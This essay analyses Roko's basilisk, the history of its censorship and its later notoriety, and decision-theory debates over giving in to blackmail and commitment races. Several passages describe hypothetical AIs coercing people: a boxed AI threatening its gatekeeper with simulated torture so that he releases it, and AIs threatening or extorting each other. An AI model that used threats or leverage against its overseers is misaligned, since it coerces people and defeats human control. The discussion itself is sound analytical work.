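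Yudkowsky made this last point a separate objection. Any AI that could influence people in this way would want them to believe the threat, but would prefer not to use any resources carrying it out. He compared it to a player in the prisoner's dilemma who wants the other player to trust him and cooperate so that he can defect. Roko's AI could bluff because nobody in the past can check, whereas Alice would see a bluff in Bob's code. Two AIs with very detailed knowledge of each other might be able to rule out bluffing if both wanted to cooperate, but Yudkowsky asked why a victim would go to that much trouble when it would only give a blackmailer a reason to hurt him.

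Step 3 is also doubtful, as Roko's own conclusion shows. If people who accept the argument refuse to build the AI, a policy of punishment makes its existence less likely, so a policy-based reasoner should reject that policy. Until it exists, the AI depends entirely on the people it would be threatening. One of Bensinger's readers joked that these people had accepted a terrible deal, and should offer the AI a half-hearted effort in return for a vast reward, promising to build a hostile AI out of spite if it didn't agree. The threat would be more effective if many groups were racing to build the same AI and no one could stop them all, because refusing to help would then achieve little.

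### Would a benevolent AI torture anyone?

Roko admitted that the punishment would be unjust, but called it "oh-so-very utilitarian", since utilitarians accept harm to some people if it prevents greater harm to others. Yudkowsky argued that an AI that tortured people could not count as friendly or utilitarian, because torture and blackmail go against common human values. In *Roko's basilisk*, RationalWiki, a website critical of pseudoscience and fringe movements, quotes him as putting the probability that a friendly AI would torture people for not helping it at about zero. He added that if he had ever expected a particular design to do so, he would have built a different AI.

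Even a strict utilitarian has less reason to carry out the threat than Roko thought. Suppose that one person in a thousand responds to it by giving everything. The AI then has to punish the other 999, and the one donor's money has to do more good than the punishment does harm. With the survival of humanity at stake, a strict utilitarian might accept even this, but only if the donation depended on the AI actually punishing people, and not merely on people believing that it would. If belief is enough, the punishment adds suffering and achieves nothing. An AI that cares about its victims therefore has a stronger reason to bluff than a selfish one.

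This objection does not cover hostile AIs, which might also prefer people to have built them sooner. The objections based on human ignorance and the AI's option of bluffing would still apply, and both hold even for people who would cooperate with their copies.

### What if you are already in the simulation?

The forum post *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* describes a version of the argument without blackmail. In it, you are deciding whether to do everything you can to create simulated people who will face the same decision, and who will suffer horribly if they decide against it. If you decide against it, you might turn out to be one of the simulated people, created by somebody who decided in favour.

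The post compares two hypotheses. In the first, you live in the ordinary world of about seven billion people, and perhaps one in ten thousand ever considers the question. In the second, people who decided in favour have filled the universe with simulated people who are all considering it. The probability that you would be considering it now is 0.0001 on the first and nearly 1 on the second, so the fact that you are considering it seems to favour the second by a factor of 10,000.

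A factor of 10,000 only multiplies the odds you started with, so the second hypothesis can remain very unlikely. If you first gave it odds of one in a billion, you should now give it odds of about one in 100,000. Its starting odds should be low because it requires a great many people to have had this strange thought, acted on it and gained the power to fill a universe with tortured minds.

The factor is doubtful. The calculation treats you as if you were picked at random from everyone who exists under each hypothesis, which philosophers call the self-sampling assumption. Elga's rule does not support this assumption, because the two hypotheses describe different possible worlds. The post's author reconsidered the factor in the comments. Exactly one person is him under either hypothesis, he reasoned, so perhaps the other people in the second should not change the odds.

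One commenter objected that the simulators in this story punish people because they fear being simulated themselves. They should therefore be busy placating their own simulators, who may not care what happens to long-dead people. The commenter allowed one exception, a chain in which each simulator punishes the people below for fear of punishment from above. Whoever is at the top of that chain must live in the real world and have nothing to fear. The commenter also said that one can imagine any number of punishers with different demands, a difficulty familiar from arguments about God.

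### Why Yudkowsky deleted the post

Yudkowsky's first reply to Roko furiously called him an idiot and said, in capital letters, that people must not think in sufficient detail about superintelligences that might blackmail them, because only such thinking could give the superintelligences a motive to carry out their threats. He thought it obvious that one should accept acausal deals that benefit both sides and ignore acausal blackmail, although he could not yet prove this formally. He then deleted the post and its comments and banned the subject from the forum.

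He gave two reasons at the time. The post might give people nightmares, and it might give distant superintelligences a motive to follow through on blackmail against anyone who thought about them in enough detail. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to do so knew the necessary detail, and he wasn't sure he knew it himself.

In 2014, he wrote that he had never thought Roko's scenario was right. He was shocked that Roko, who believed he had found an idea that would get people tortured, had immediately published it. He had also thought at once of similar ideas, and feared that some unknown variant might survive the obvious objections.

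Yudkowsky's later account fits his original comment fairly well, since he already doubted then that anyone could know enough. But in that comment he also warned that Roko had potentially given superintelligences a motive to do extremely evil things, and he never called the scenario wrong. Outsiders who concluded that he believed in the basilisk were mistaken, but he had given them good reason to think so.

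His policy was meant for information hazards, meaning information that can harm people who learn it or let others do harm. Examples include a description that sets off someone's anxiety disorder and instructions for making a dangerous weapon. In legend, a basilisk is a reptile that kills with a glance. David Langford gave the word its newer meaning in "BLIT", a 1988 science fiction story in which vandals spray-paint an image that destroys the minds of people who see it. Yudkowsky compared posting a possible basilisk to painting one on a wall.

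Yudkowsky argued that reading Roko's post could not benefit anyone, so even a small chance of harm was enough reason to remove it. This overlooks the fact that someone who encounters the idea elsewhere, or thinks of it alone, is better off having seen it with a good refutation. Yudkowsky's rule also prevented such refutations, because experts who followed it would not say why a dangerous-looking idea fails, in case somebody used the explanation to repair it. For that reason, he was reluctant to explain his own objections, and did so only in 2014.

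### How the ban made it famous

A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added the affair to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong and told readers that the forum's members really believed in the idea. The passage grew into its own article. Because LessWrong's users could not discuss the subject on their own site, RationalWiki remained the main source about it for several years. Its editors found Roko's reasoning hard to follow and took it for an argument in favour of Yudkowsky's programme.

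The webcomic *xkcd* mentioned the basilisk in 2014. That July, David Auerbach's *Slate* article "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time" described LessWrong's members as frightened of it and claimed that at least some of them accepted all of its premises. Bensinger objects that Auerbach never considered how many, if any, did. According to Bensinger, RationalWiki also reported that people used the argument to raise money but cited no example, and other websites repeated the claim.

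LessWrong had lifted the ban by the time Bensinger wrote in 2015. He thought it had been a bad strategy. If Yudkowsky believed that someone might repair the argument, he should not have drawn attention to it by shouting at Roko in public, and if he did not believe that, there was no point in continuing the ban. Yudkowsky has since called removing the post "a huge mistake". One of Bensinger's readers suspected that Yudkowsky had wanted the publicity. Others replied that the forum carried no advertisements, that such publicity did it no good, and that his anger and haste were enough to explain what he did.

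The affair is weaker evidence against censorship in general because, as another reader pointed out, nobody hears about censorship that works. His example was Reddit's technology forum, where a program deleted every post about Tesla for over a year before anyone noticed. Yudkowsky, by contrast, removed a post that many people had already read and announced the removal in an angry public comment.

The story also spread because it was familiar. RationalWiki introduced the basilisk as a futurist version of Pascal's wager, Blaise Pascal's argument that it is prudent to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, the anthropologist Beth Singler (2018) traces the basilisk's debt to older religious arguments. She treats the expectation of a superintelligence with its own purposes as an example of implicit religion, meaning commitments that take a religious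 form among people who may not call themselves religious. She is interested that this expectation arose in a community that aims to perfect human reason and derides religion.

Bensinger suspects that part of the likeness came from the retelling, because people tend to turn a strange idea into the nearest religious one. He has a point about Roko's post, which urged readers to make sure the AI never existed, whereas Pascal wanted his readers to seek God. Singler's comparison fits the popular version better, in which people must serve the AI or suffer. The argument's problems lie in what people can know about the AI and what the AI would gain, and the resemblance does not show that either version is unsound.

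### Who took it seriously?

The best-known evidence of distress is a single sentence by Roko, who wrote that one person at SIAI, who wished to remain anonymous, had been so worried about possible punishment that they had terrible nightmares. In later retellings, this became a forum full of panicking users. A commenter on Bensinger's post described the person who had been "hideously upset" as a man with very strong emotions who was prone to anxiety and obsession. Roko was unhappy too, and later wished he had never learned about any of these ideas.

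There is much less evidence that people accepted the argument. The writer Gwern Branwen, a long-standing LessWrong user, reported that only a few members seemed to take it very seriously. He found it funny that outsiders kept explaining who believed in the basilisk to people who were themselves counterexamples. According to LessWrong's article, writers who claim otherwise have cited only the forum's moderation. LessWrong has an interest in playing the matter down, but its critics have not produced a list of believers despite having had years to do so. The closest to converts in these discussions are two people whom one commenter had met. Each hoped that a future AI would reward him for a project that made its creation more likely, but neither had got the idea from Roko.

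More people feared the basilisk than believed in it. In 2023, a LessWrong moderator wrote that about once a month a new user arrived worried about the basilisk or some other form of acausal extortion. That count includes only users who posted about it. The moderator also knew roughly a hundred people who took acausal dealings seriously as a subject and were not worried about them.

Since 2025, some news reports have linked the basilisk to the Zizians, a group named after Jack "Ziz" LaSota, a former participant in the rationalist community. The group has ties to six deaths in California, Pennsylvania and Vermont. In the *New York Times* article *She Wanted to Save the World From A.I. Then She Started Killing*, Beam (2025) reports that LaSota could not stop thinking about the basilisk. He quotes her blog, where she wrote that she had come to believe that all the unfriendly AIs together would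 torture her "until the end of the universe" if she kept trying to save the world. Longreads' *the delirious violent impossible true story of the zizians* (2025), which recommends a long report by Evan Ratliff in *Wired*, lists the basilisk among the ideas readers of the story must understand.

Roko imagined a benevolent AI that punished people for doing too little to save the world, whereas LaSota expected hostile AIs to punish her for trying to save it. Beam adds that she became obsessed with an obscure rationalist theory, which she took to mean that one should never back down from a confrontation. Roko's threat could not work on someone who followed that rule, because it depends on people backing down.

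The reporting documents that LaSota was preoccupied with the idea, but none of it shows that the idea led to a killing. Beam writes that the killings seemed to have more to do with revenge and mental health problems than with ideology. WTOP News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026), an Associated Press report, mentions the group's radical beliefs about AI, veganism, animal rights and gender identity, but not the basilisk.

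Several of the criminal cases are unresolved. In June 2026, Pennsylvania prosecutors charged one member with murdering her parents, which she denies. Another has pleaded not guilty to murdering a border agent in Vermont and could face the death penalty. According to The Independent's *Members of Zizians group attend hearing ahead of Maryland trespassing trial*, a third is charged with killing a California landlord, and two more were awaiting trial in January 2026 over an earlier attack on the same man.

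Moise (2026) notes in *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare* that LaSota is not charged with any of the killings, though Beam reports that prosecutors have suggested she was the force behind the violence. She denies that she and her friends are a cult. She has pleaded not guilty to a federal charge of illegally possessing guns and ammunition. Fenton (2026) reports in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* that she will represent herself.

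### Advice for frightened readers

The moderator who counted the worried newcomers noticed that explanations seldom helped them. When someone explained why the basilisk does not work, the newcomer would ask about a special case it had not covered. The moderator thought that many were caught in a loop of anxiety, in which each attempt to reach certainty gave them something new to worry about. The moderator believed the way out was to find another interesting subject and let the anxiety fade.

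The moderator's 2023 guidance is that nobody needs to worry. Making a specific deal with a superintelligence would require simulating it in great detail, which might take a brain the size of a planet. Vaguely imagining a future AI is not enough. Dealings between distant superintelligences would also probably involve many of them, with their own norms and laws, so a human would be like a child in a room full of adults rather than alone with a single blackmailer.

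Most of the advice is practical, such as getting sleep, exercising (starting with a ten-minute walk if need be) and spending time with friends, preferably in person. It also recommends seeing a therapist, and a psychiatrist if the thoughts are persistent and intrusive. The moderator guessed that depression or anxiety needing medical attention played a part in more than 30% of cases lasting over a month.

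Another argument in the guidance is that acausal dealings are either dangerous, in which case you should not think about them, or not dangerous, in which case worrying is a waste of time. This will not comfort someone who is afraid of having thought about them too much already, which was the main fear of one reader who had been worrying for about ten months. The argument from ignorance is more useful to him. Ten months of imagining an AI's character in general terms have not put him in Alice's position, because he still has no way of telling what a particular AI would do.

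Another reader objected that telling people to move on is not an argument, and that frightened people may resent it if nobody has taken their reasons seriously. The moderator partly agreed and called the practical suggestions first guesses. The moderator had never seen anyone go from badly worried to calm, and asked readers who had managed it what had worked.

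## What do decision theories say about giving in to threats?

Roko's AI has never sent anyone a message and may never exist, so the main objections to fearing it concern what people can know. But even when an ordinary blackmailer has sent a letter, decision theorists disagree about whether a rational person should pay her.

### One letter, three theories

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, describe a blackmailer who has information that would cost her and her victim $1 million each if it became public. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running, so she starts it only if she confidently predicts that the victim would pay after receiving her letter.

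She has to be very confident that he will pay. If *p* is the probability that he does, her expected profit is $1,000 × *p* − $1,000,000 × (1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above about 99.9%.

A causal reasoner who gets the letter will pay. The program is already running, and he loses $1,000 by paying instead of $1 million. An evidential reasoner also pays. He already knows he has the letter, so learning that he had paid would be much better news than learning that he had refused. The blackmailer can work this out in advance, so she can safely blackmail them both.

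Under functional decision theory, the victim should refuse. He considers what would happen if the decision procedure he is following led to a different answer. A blackmailer who predicts him accurately has a model of that procedure in her head, so the same answer appears in her prediction and in his choice. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence and compare it to two working calculators on opposite sides of the world, both adding 6,288 and 1,048. Neither calculator affects the other, but it makes little sense to imagine one showing a different total while the other still shows 7,336. If the victim's procedure led to refusal, the blackmailer would have predicted refusal and never started the program. He therefore compares losing $1,000 if he pays with losing nothing if he refuses.

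The formulas show where the theories differ. Let *V* be the value of the outcome, *x* what the person has observed (here, the letter) and *a* a possible act. Each theory picks the act with the highest expected value E, but calculates it differently:

- evidential: E(*V* | *x*, *a*)
- causal: E(*V* | *x*, do(*a*))
- functional: E(*V* | do(*F*(*x*) = *a*))

The "do", which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means setting something directly and changing only what depends on it. A causal reasoner sets his act, which leaves the blackmailer's earlier prediction unchanged. A functional reasoner sets *F*(*x*), the output of his decision procedure when its input is *x*, and the prediction changes too. The letter is a given fact in the first two formulas but only an input to the procedure in the third, so the functional reasoner can conclude that he would never have received it if the procedure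 had led to refusal.

### How well must the blackmailer predict?

In a simpler example, an agent loses 1 by paying a blackmailer and 10 by being punished. An agent known to pay has a 0.9 probability of being threatened, while an agent known to refuse has a 0.05 probability. Blackmailers always punish refusal.

| | Chance of a threat | Loss if a threat comes | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known payer | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
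| Known refuser | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 |

Suppose an agent who has been threatened loses 1 unit by giving in and 10 by refusing. Causal decision theory compares these two losses and recommends giving in. Functional decision theory compares the average loss from each policy before any threat arrives, and it recommends refusing if blackmailers rarely threaten refusers. For example, if agents who give in are threatened 90% of the time, they lose 0.9 units on average. Refusing is then the better policy as long as refusers are threatened less than 9% of the time.

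More generally, let *C* be the cost of paying and *H* the harm threatened. Refusing is the better rule if refusers receive threats less than *C*/*H* times as often as payers do. That fraction is a tenth in the simple example and a thousandth in the blackmail letter. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this consequence. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of refusers, a rule of refusing costs $900 on average, and a functional reasoner refuses. At 0.11% it would cost $1,100, so he pays. (They print the second figure as 0.011%, evidently a slip.)

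So under functional decision theory, people should sometimes give in. They should pay a blackmailer who threatens everyone indiscriminately if paying is less bad than the punishment. The worst threats are also the hardest to refuse. If the harm is a million times worse than giving in, refusing is better only if refusers receive threats less than a millionth as often as payers. Bluffing makes refusal easier. If the blackmailers in the simple example punished only half of those who refused, the limit would rise from 9% to 18%.

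A causal reasoner may also refuse. If he expects to meet more blackmailers, he can refuse this one to discourage the others. Before the first letter arrives, he would also pay for a way to bind himself to refuse. The theories disagree about what someone should do if he already has the letter, has made no binding promise and will never face another blackmailer.

### Pressing "Reset"

Yudkowsky applied this kind of reasoning to Armstrong's boxed AI when he said he would always press the reset button. An AI that could predict this response would have no reason to threaten him. He added that he would not be pressing the button to stop the AI before it tortured anyone, since it might already have done so.

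This is a good reply because the AI needs very accurate copies of Dave to make him doubt that he is the original, and those copies also let it predict very accurately what he will do. An AI with only a rough idea of Dave might threaten him by mistake, but Elga's principle would then give him no reason to think he was one of its simulations.

The button also gives the AI something to lose. The human blackmailer risks $1 million of her own money, but an AI that expects to stay locked up forever might as well try a threat that will probably fail. Even so, if Dave is selfish and faces a thousand years of torture, refusing makes sense for him only if the AI's predictions are almost never wrong. If he cares about what the AI would do to humanity, giving in is much worse for him, so he can refuse even when its predictions are less accurate.

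In the same discussion, one participant admitted not knowing how to derive the rule that agents should ignore threats but accept trades that benefit both sides, because the rule relied on parts of the policy-based theories that nobody had worked out.

One difficulty is telling a threat from an offer. In *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, a forum writer notes that if you judge every proposal by its payoffs alone, someone who refrains from blowing up your car seems to be giving you a present. To tell the two apart, you need to know what would have happened by default, but once the bargaining has started, the default is no longer possible. The writer suspects that the word "blackmail" just expresses an intuition that one should not cooperate, and that the rule against giving in to blackmail mostly relies on that intuition to identify which proposals to refuse.

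The usual way to tell a threat from a trade is to ask what the other party would have done if it had no hope of influencing you. Suppose an AI is torturing a billion beings and offers to stop if you do what it wants. If it started only to get you to comply, this is a threat, and you should refuse. If it simply enjoys torture, it is offering a trade, and you might accept. But an AI could have altered itself long ago to enjoy torture so that it could make such offers. You would then have to know why it came to enjoy torture, and nobody can check the history of a distant superintelligence.

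Yudkowsky has since defended the rule by comparing people to rocks. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"*, a forum question from 2025, quotes his view that a rational agent should do at least as well as a rock, unless someone is willing to accept a loss to punish its particular way of deciding. Nobody profits by threatening a rock. He argues that an agent gains from being able to respond to offers of trade, but not from being able to respond to threats. The comparison explains why the rule is attractive, but not how to tell which proposals are threats.

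### XOR blackmail

Soares and Benja Fallenstein devised a case, called XOR blackmail, that exposes a further weakness in evidential reasoners. "XOR" is short for "exclusive or", which means that exactly one of two statements is true. A man hears a rumour that his house has termites, which would cost him $1 million. A predictor known for her honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether he would pay her $1,000 if he received a certain letter. In the letter, she explains that she sends it only if exactly one of these is true: there are no termites and he will pay, or there are termites and he will not pay.

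| | He would pay | He would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| No termites | Letter; he loses $1,000 | No letter; he loses nothing |
| Termites | No letter; he loses $1,000,000 | Letter; he loses $1,000,000 |

An evidential reasoner who receives the letter pays, because once it has arrived, paying would prove that the house is sound and refusing would prove that it has termites. But paying has no effect on whether the house has termites. If one house in ten has them, someone disposed to pay loses $100,900 on average and someone disposed to refuse loses $100,000, because payers also send the predictor money when their houses are sound.

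Causal and functional reasoners both refuse to pay, but for different reasons. The causal reasoner refuses because paying cannot affect the termites. He thinks that if he had paid, the letter would still have come and his house would still have had termites, so a perfect predictor would have been wrong. The functional reasoner thinks that if he had paid, the letter would never have come. He refuses because changing his decision procedure would change whether he got the letter but not whether he had termites.

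Knowing his own inclinations helps an evidential reasoner with some other problems, but not with this one. Even if the man knows he is going to pay, he still thinks refusing would mean he had termites. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a competent predictor could reliably take money from any evidential reasoner this way.

They are right about someone who waits for the letter before deciding. But if he chose a rule beforehand, he could compare $100,900 with $100,000 and decide to refuse, while still judging each rule by how good it would be to learn that he had adopted it. So the case counts against evidential reasoning that treats the letter as settled, but not against an evidential version of the policy-based theories.

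In XOR blackmail, the predictor makes money by choosing when to send a true letter. She never harms anyone, so despite its name, the problem involves no threat. Resolving to ignore threats would not protect an agent from her unless the resolution also covered carefully selected news.

### What if the threat has already arrived?

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and published his objections in a 2018 blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory*. In his example, you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer will keep it secret. She is extremely good at predicting people but can make mistakes, and you know you will never be in such a situation again. Schwarz calls it insane to refuse. He argues that "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," so it is irrelevant that people who refuse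 seldom receive threats.

Schwarz's example needs a more accurate predictor than it seems to. If ruin is as bad as losing $1 million, functional decision theory recommends refusing only if the blackmailer mistakenly threatens fewer than one in a million of the people who would refuse. But she could be that reliable, and then his objection would stand. He admits that it is not much of an argument, since neither side can prove its judgement from premises that the other accepts.

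William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, makes the same objection with a case he calls Bomb. You are the last person in the universe and must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take it. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you to see which you would choose, and put a bomb in Left only if she predicted Right. She left a note saying she predicted Right. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions.

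MacAskill says that under functional decision theory you should take Left, because a rule of taking Left almost always saves $100 and carries only a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning. But you can see the bomb, so you know that you will burn if you take Left. He thinks any plausible theory must respect a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which you should choose the act with the best result if you are certain what each act will bring.

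He doesn't say whether the simulated person saw a bomb. One commenter points out that if the simulation saw an empty box, the policy-based theories let you take Right when you see a bomb, because the predictor never tested what you would do in that case. The theories recommend burning only if she predicted how you would react to seeing the bomb.

Abram Demski, who works on policy-based theories, defends even that recommendation. He thinks a decision problem should include an explanation of how people come to be in it, and that we should judge a rule by the probabilities before anyone has seen anything. By that standard, the rule of taking Left does very well, because almost everyone who follows it finds an empty box.

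MacAskill objects that this standard would have people ignore what they learn. If you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but have since found that you like hummus better, he says, avocado is still the better choice by your earlier beliefs. Demski replies that a rule can prescribe different acts depending on what you learn. The rule "choose whichever you turn out to like" was the best one even by your earlier beliefs. In ordinary cases, the best rule therefore recommends the same act as updating on the evidence. The two can recommend different acts when what you see depends on a prediction of how you would react to it.

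A LessWrong user called dxu answered Schwarz by arguing that the person facing the threat may be imaginary. The blackmailer has to consider an imaginary version of you that has received her letter and reasons as you do, so if you find that you refuse, you are very probably that version. Schwarz replied in 2020 that he was sure he was real, and that nothing he did could make him merely hypothetical. He can be sure of this if the blackmailer only thinks about him in the abstract, but not if she runs a conscious simulation of him. Like Elga's Dr. Evil, he then can't tell whether he is the original or the simulation.

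Even then, the argument works only for people who care about their originals. If Dave is a copy whose refusal convinces the AI not to threaten the real Dave, he has protected someone else and may suffer for it himself. The commenter who discussed what the simulation saw also noted that updateless decision theory ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". It can't represent the wishes of someone who cares only about whichever person he turns out to be. Before the AI copied him, a completely selfish Dave might still wish he could bind himself to refuse. But once he was unsure whether he was the original or a copy, he would have no selfish reason to keep that commitment.

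### Do refusers really do better?

The main argument for functional decision theory is that people who follow it get more of what they want. Schwarz replies that this depends on whom you compare. Among people who have already received the letter, those who pay do better than those who refuse. People who would refuse do better only if you also count those who never received a letter. He prefers to compare how people following each theory do in a given situation, however they got into it, but grants that he cannot prove this is the right test.

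In 2026, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog revived the dispute with *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. The blogger accepts that it is useful to be disposed to refuse threats, but argues that decision theory is about which acts are rational, and that an act can be irrational even when the disposition to do it is useful.

One defender, replying on LessWrong, appealed to a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a driver finds you dying in the desert. He will take you to the city only if he predicts that you will pay him afterwards, and once you arrive, nothing can force you to pay. Causal and evidential reasoners wouldn't pay, so he leaves them to die. This is the most persuasive example in favour of judging people by the rules they follow, perhaps because paying also seems decent. Yudkowsky and Soares also noticed that this sense of decency influences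 people's judgment. They argue that the choice has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where many people's intuitions favour taking the extra $1,000.

Neither side can settle the matter by totaling winnings across all possible cases, because anyone can invent a case that punishes followers of a particular theory. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore claim only that their theory does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on what the person does in the situation at hand. They admit they have no precise definition of fairness. Schwarz points out that a causal theorist could call Newcomb's problem unfair, since the winnings depend on what is already in a box, which the player can no longer change.

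He also describes a case in which functional decision theory seems to make its followers worse off. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed the theory. If the theory recommended against having children, his father would probably not have had him, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. The theory therefore implies that he should have children, even though he already exists and could avoid the misery by not having them, as a follower of causal decision theory would.

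### Which predictors count?

Refusing to give in to a threat protects an agent who follows functional decision theory only if the threatener's prediction depends in the right way on the agent's decision procedure. It is unclear when this condition holds, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that finding a method to determine this is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

Part of the difficulty is mathematical. If a procedure leads to paying on a given input, it does so by logical necessity, so asking what would happen if it led to refusing means supposing something impossible. Schwarz points out that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from an impossibility. It would then be equally true that the blackmailer would stay away if the procedure led to refusing and that she would not. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow from an unproved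 conjecture and from its negation, though one of the two must be false. That shows that people have useful habits for such reasoning, but it doesn't provide rules for deciding what would follow from an impossible supposition.

MacAskill adds that predictors seldom need to model anyone's reasoning. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take two. A blackmailer could guess from a victim's job or nationality that he will pay. Functional decision theory treats this as only a statistical link, so the victim should pay, because refusing would not change the guess. The theory may therefore recommend the same choice as causal decision theory against most human blackmailers, who rely on rough impressions. The case for refusing is clearest against a mind that can simulate its victim in detail. MacAskill doubts that there is a sharp line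 between a statistical link and a prediction, and finds it implausible that a tiny change in how the guess was made could reverse what one ought to do.

MacAskill also argues that there is no fact about whether two physical processes run the same procedure. His example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign whenever ours would not, and omits it whenever ours would show one. The two machines compute different things if the sign means the same in both places, but they compute the same thing in different notation if it means the opposite there. MacAskill thinks the answer depends on how we interpret the display. Under a loose enough interpretation, some part of the American economy might run your decision procedure, and you would have to consider how your choice about a blackmailer would change it.

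One of the 2026 replies suggests that two systems count as the same for this purpose if knowing what one outputs helps you work out what the other outputs. The calculators pass this test. Suppose your twin runs on a programming language just like yours, except that capital and small letters have swapped roles. You can prove that translating a program between the two languages never changes what it does, so if you cooperate, your twin does too. Another reader noted that causal decision theory has a similar gap, since nobody has explained what an intervention fundamentally is without circularity.

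The test works well for exact copies and for copies in a different notation. It helps less with the cases Bentham's Bulldog raises, such as a person and their brother, or two successive versions of a chatbot, where the procedures are similar but nobody can prove that their outputs match. The test therefore clearly covers a captor with perfect duplicates of its victim, but not an AI with only a rough model. The theory has no settled advice for someone who receives a threat from such an AI.

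### Refusing without a new theory

Some critics think people can get the benefits of refusing without functional decision theory. Schwarz points out that vengeful people who follow causal decision theory rarely face blackmail either. If a victim is so proud that he would rather be ruined along with his blackmailer than pay her, refusing leads to the outcome he prefers, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave him alone. MacAskill suggests applying causal decision theory to people's characters as well as their acts. It can then be right to become someone who refuses blackmail, even if each refusal is the wrong act.

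A defender's essay, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, moves some way towards the critics' position. Everyone in the dispute would choose, before meeting a good enough predictor, to bind themselves to refuse. The essay proposes that people commit now, once and for all, to whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who later refuses a blackmailer can then explain this as loyalty to his past self, without claiming that refusing is rational. The essay accepts that the same commitment applies in Bomb, and imagines a man who weeps, rages at the predictor and takes the box that kills him. It treats whether a real person could do this as an empirical question.

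That question matters because a predictor responds to what people will actually do. If someone sincerely resolves to refuse but would break down under threat, a good predictor will expect him to give in. Pride may be more dependable than a resolution, since a proud victim will still want to refuse when he is threatened.

Academic philosophers have mostly sided with the critics. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) presented functional decision theory in the *Journal of Philosophy*, a leading journal. Bentham's Bulldog had counted Levinstein as the theory's only academic supporter, but lowered the count to zero after learning that Levinstein does not accept it. A LessWrong reader objected that this count leaves out accomplished philosophers at AI companies, a significant share of whom accept some version of the theory.

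The dispute matters most to someone who already faces a credible threat. Before a threat is made, both sides think it wise to be known as someone who refuses, provided the threatener considers what kind of person she is dealing with before committing to the threat.

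## What happens when both sides can commit in advance?

A blackmailer who learns that her victim always refuses has good reason to leave him alone, but she may prefer not to learn it. If she has already committed to punishing everyone who refuses, regardless of their own commitments, his commitment won't deter her, and both will suffer when he refuses. A reader of Armstrong's post about the boxed AI suggested that anyone who might ever want to blackmail somebody should immediately announce that they will ignore other people's commitments to refuse.

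Derek Parfit described such a collision in 1984. Two people who can read each other's characters share a desert island. One has a bomb and has become someone who always carries out his threats, so the other has to work as his slave. The slave frees himself by visibly becoming someone who ignores threats. Parfit points out that this works only because the bomber foolishly hasn't threatened to disregard such a change. Then the bomber briefly forgets this change and threatens to blow up the island unless he gets a coconut. The other man refuses, and both die. Like MacAskill later, Parfit thought it rational to become someone who ignores threats but irrational to refuse the coconut.

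### Commitment races

Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, warns that advanced AIs could ruin each other in this way. He describes agents that choose acts only by their expected consequences, regardless of how their situation came about, as both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless doing so would damage their reputation too much.

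One of his examples is Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The payoffs below come from *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026). Ann's payoff is the first number in each cell.

| | Ben swerves | Ben drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Ann swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| Ann drives on | 5, 1 | −9, −9 |

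If Ben sees Ann throw her steering wheel out of the window, he can get 1 by swerving or −9 by driving on, so he swerves and she gets 5. Ben could do the same to her, so each wants to commit first. If both throw out their wheels before seeing what the other has done, they crash.

Ann may still think the risk worth taking. Let *p* be the probability that Ben has already thrown out his steering wheel, and suppose that both would swerve if neither had. Committing is then worth 5(1 − *p*) − 9*p* = 5 − 14*p* to her, and waiting is worth 3(1 − *p*) + *p* = 3 − 2*p*, so committing is better whenever *p* is below 1/6.

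Being first means settling your own behaviour before you learn how the other side has settled theirs, and has little to do with who acts earlier in time. An agent that thinks about its opponent for long enough may discover that the opponent has already committed, and by then its best reply is to give way. It therefore has a reason to commit early, before it has thought much about which commitments are wise. Kokotajlo thinks the pressure to commit early is greatest between minds that deal with each other acausally, because each can follow the other's reasoning and neither can bluff.

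In the worst case described in *The Commitment Races problem*, two AIs have each committed to punishing bullies but define bullying slightly differently. One defines it as asking for more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. Suppose they have $10 to share, but the second side can use no more than $5. Nash's rule gives them $5 each, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives $6.67 to the first side and $3.33 to the second. If each side uses the rule that favours it, their demands total $11.67, and they go to war although both meant only to defend themselves.

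A commenter objected that a commitment is useless unless the other side sees it, so Ben could protect himself by wearing a blindfold. Kokotajlo answered that each driver would still have to guess what precautions the other had taken, and that two wrong guesses would still end in a crash. He also considered the objection that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people today. He replied that people can't swear lifelong vengeance at will, whereas an AI might only have to alter its code. He isn't certain that the problem is big.

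### Refusing some of the time

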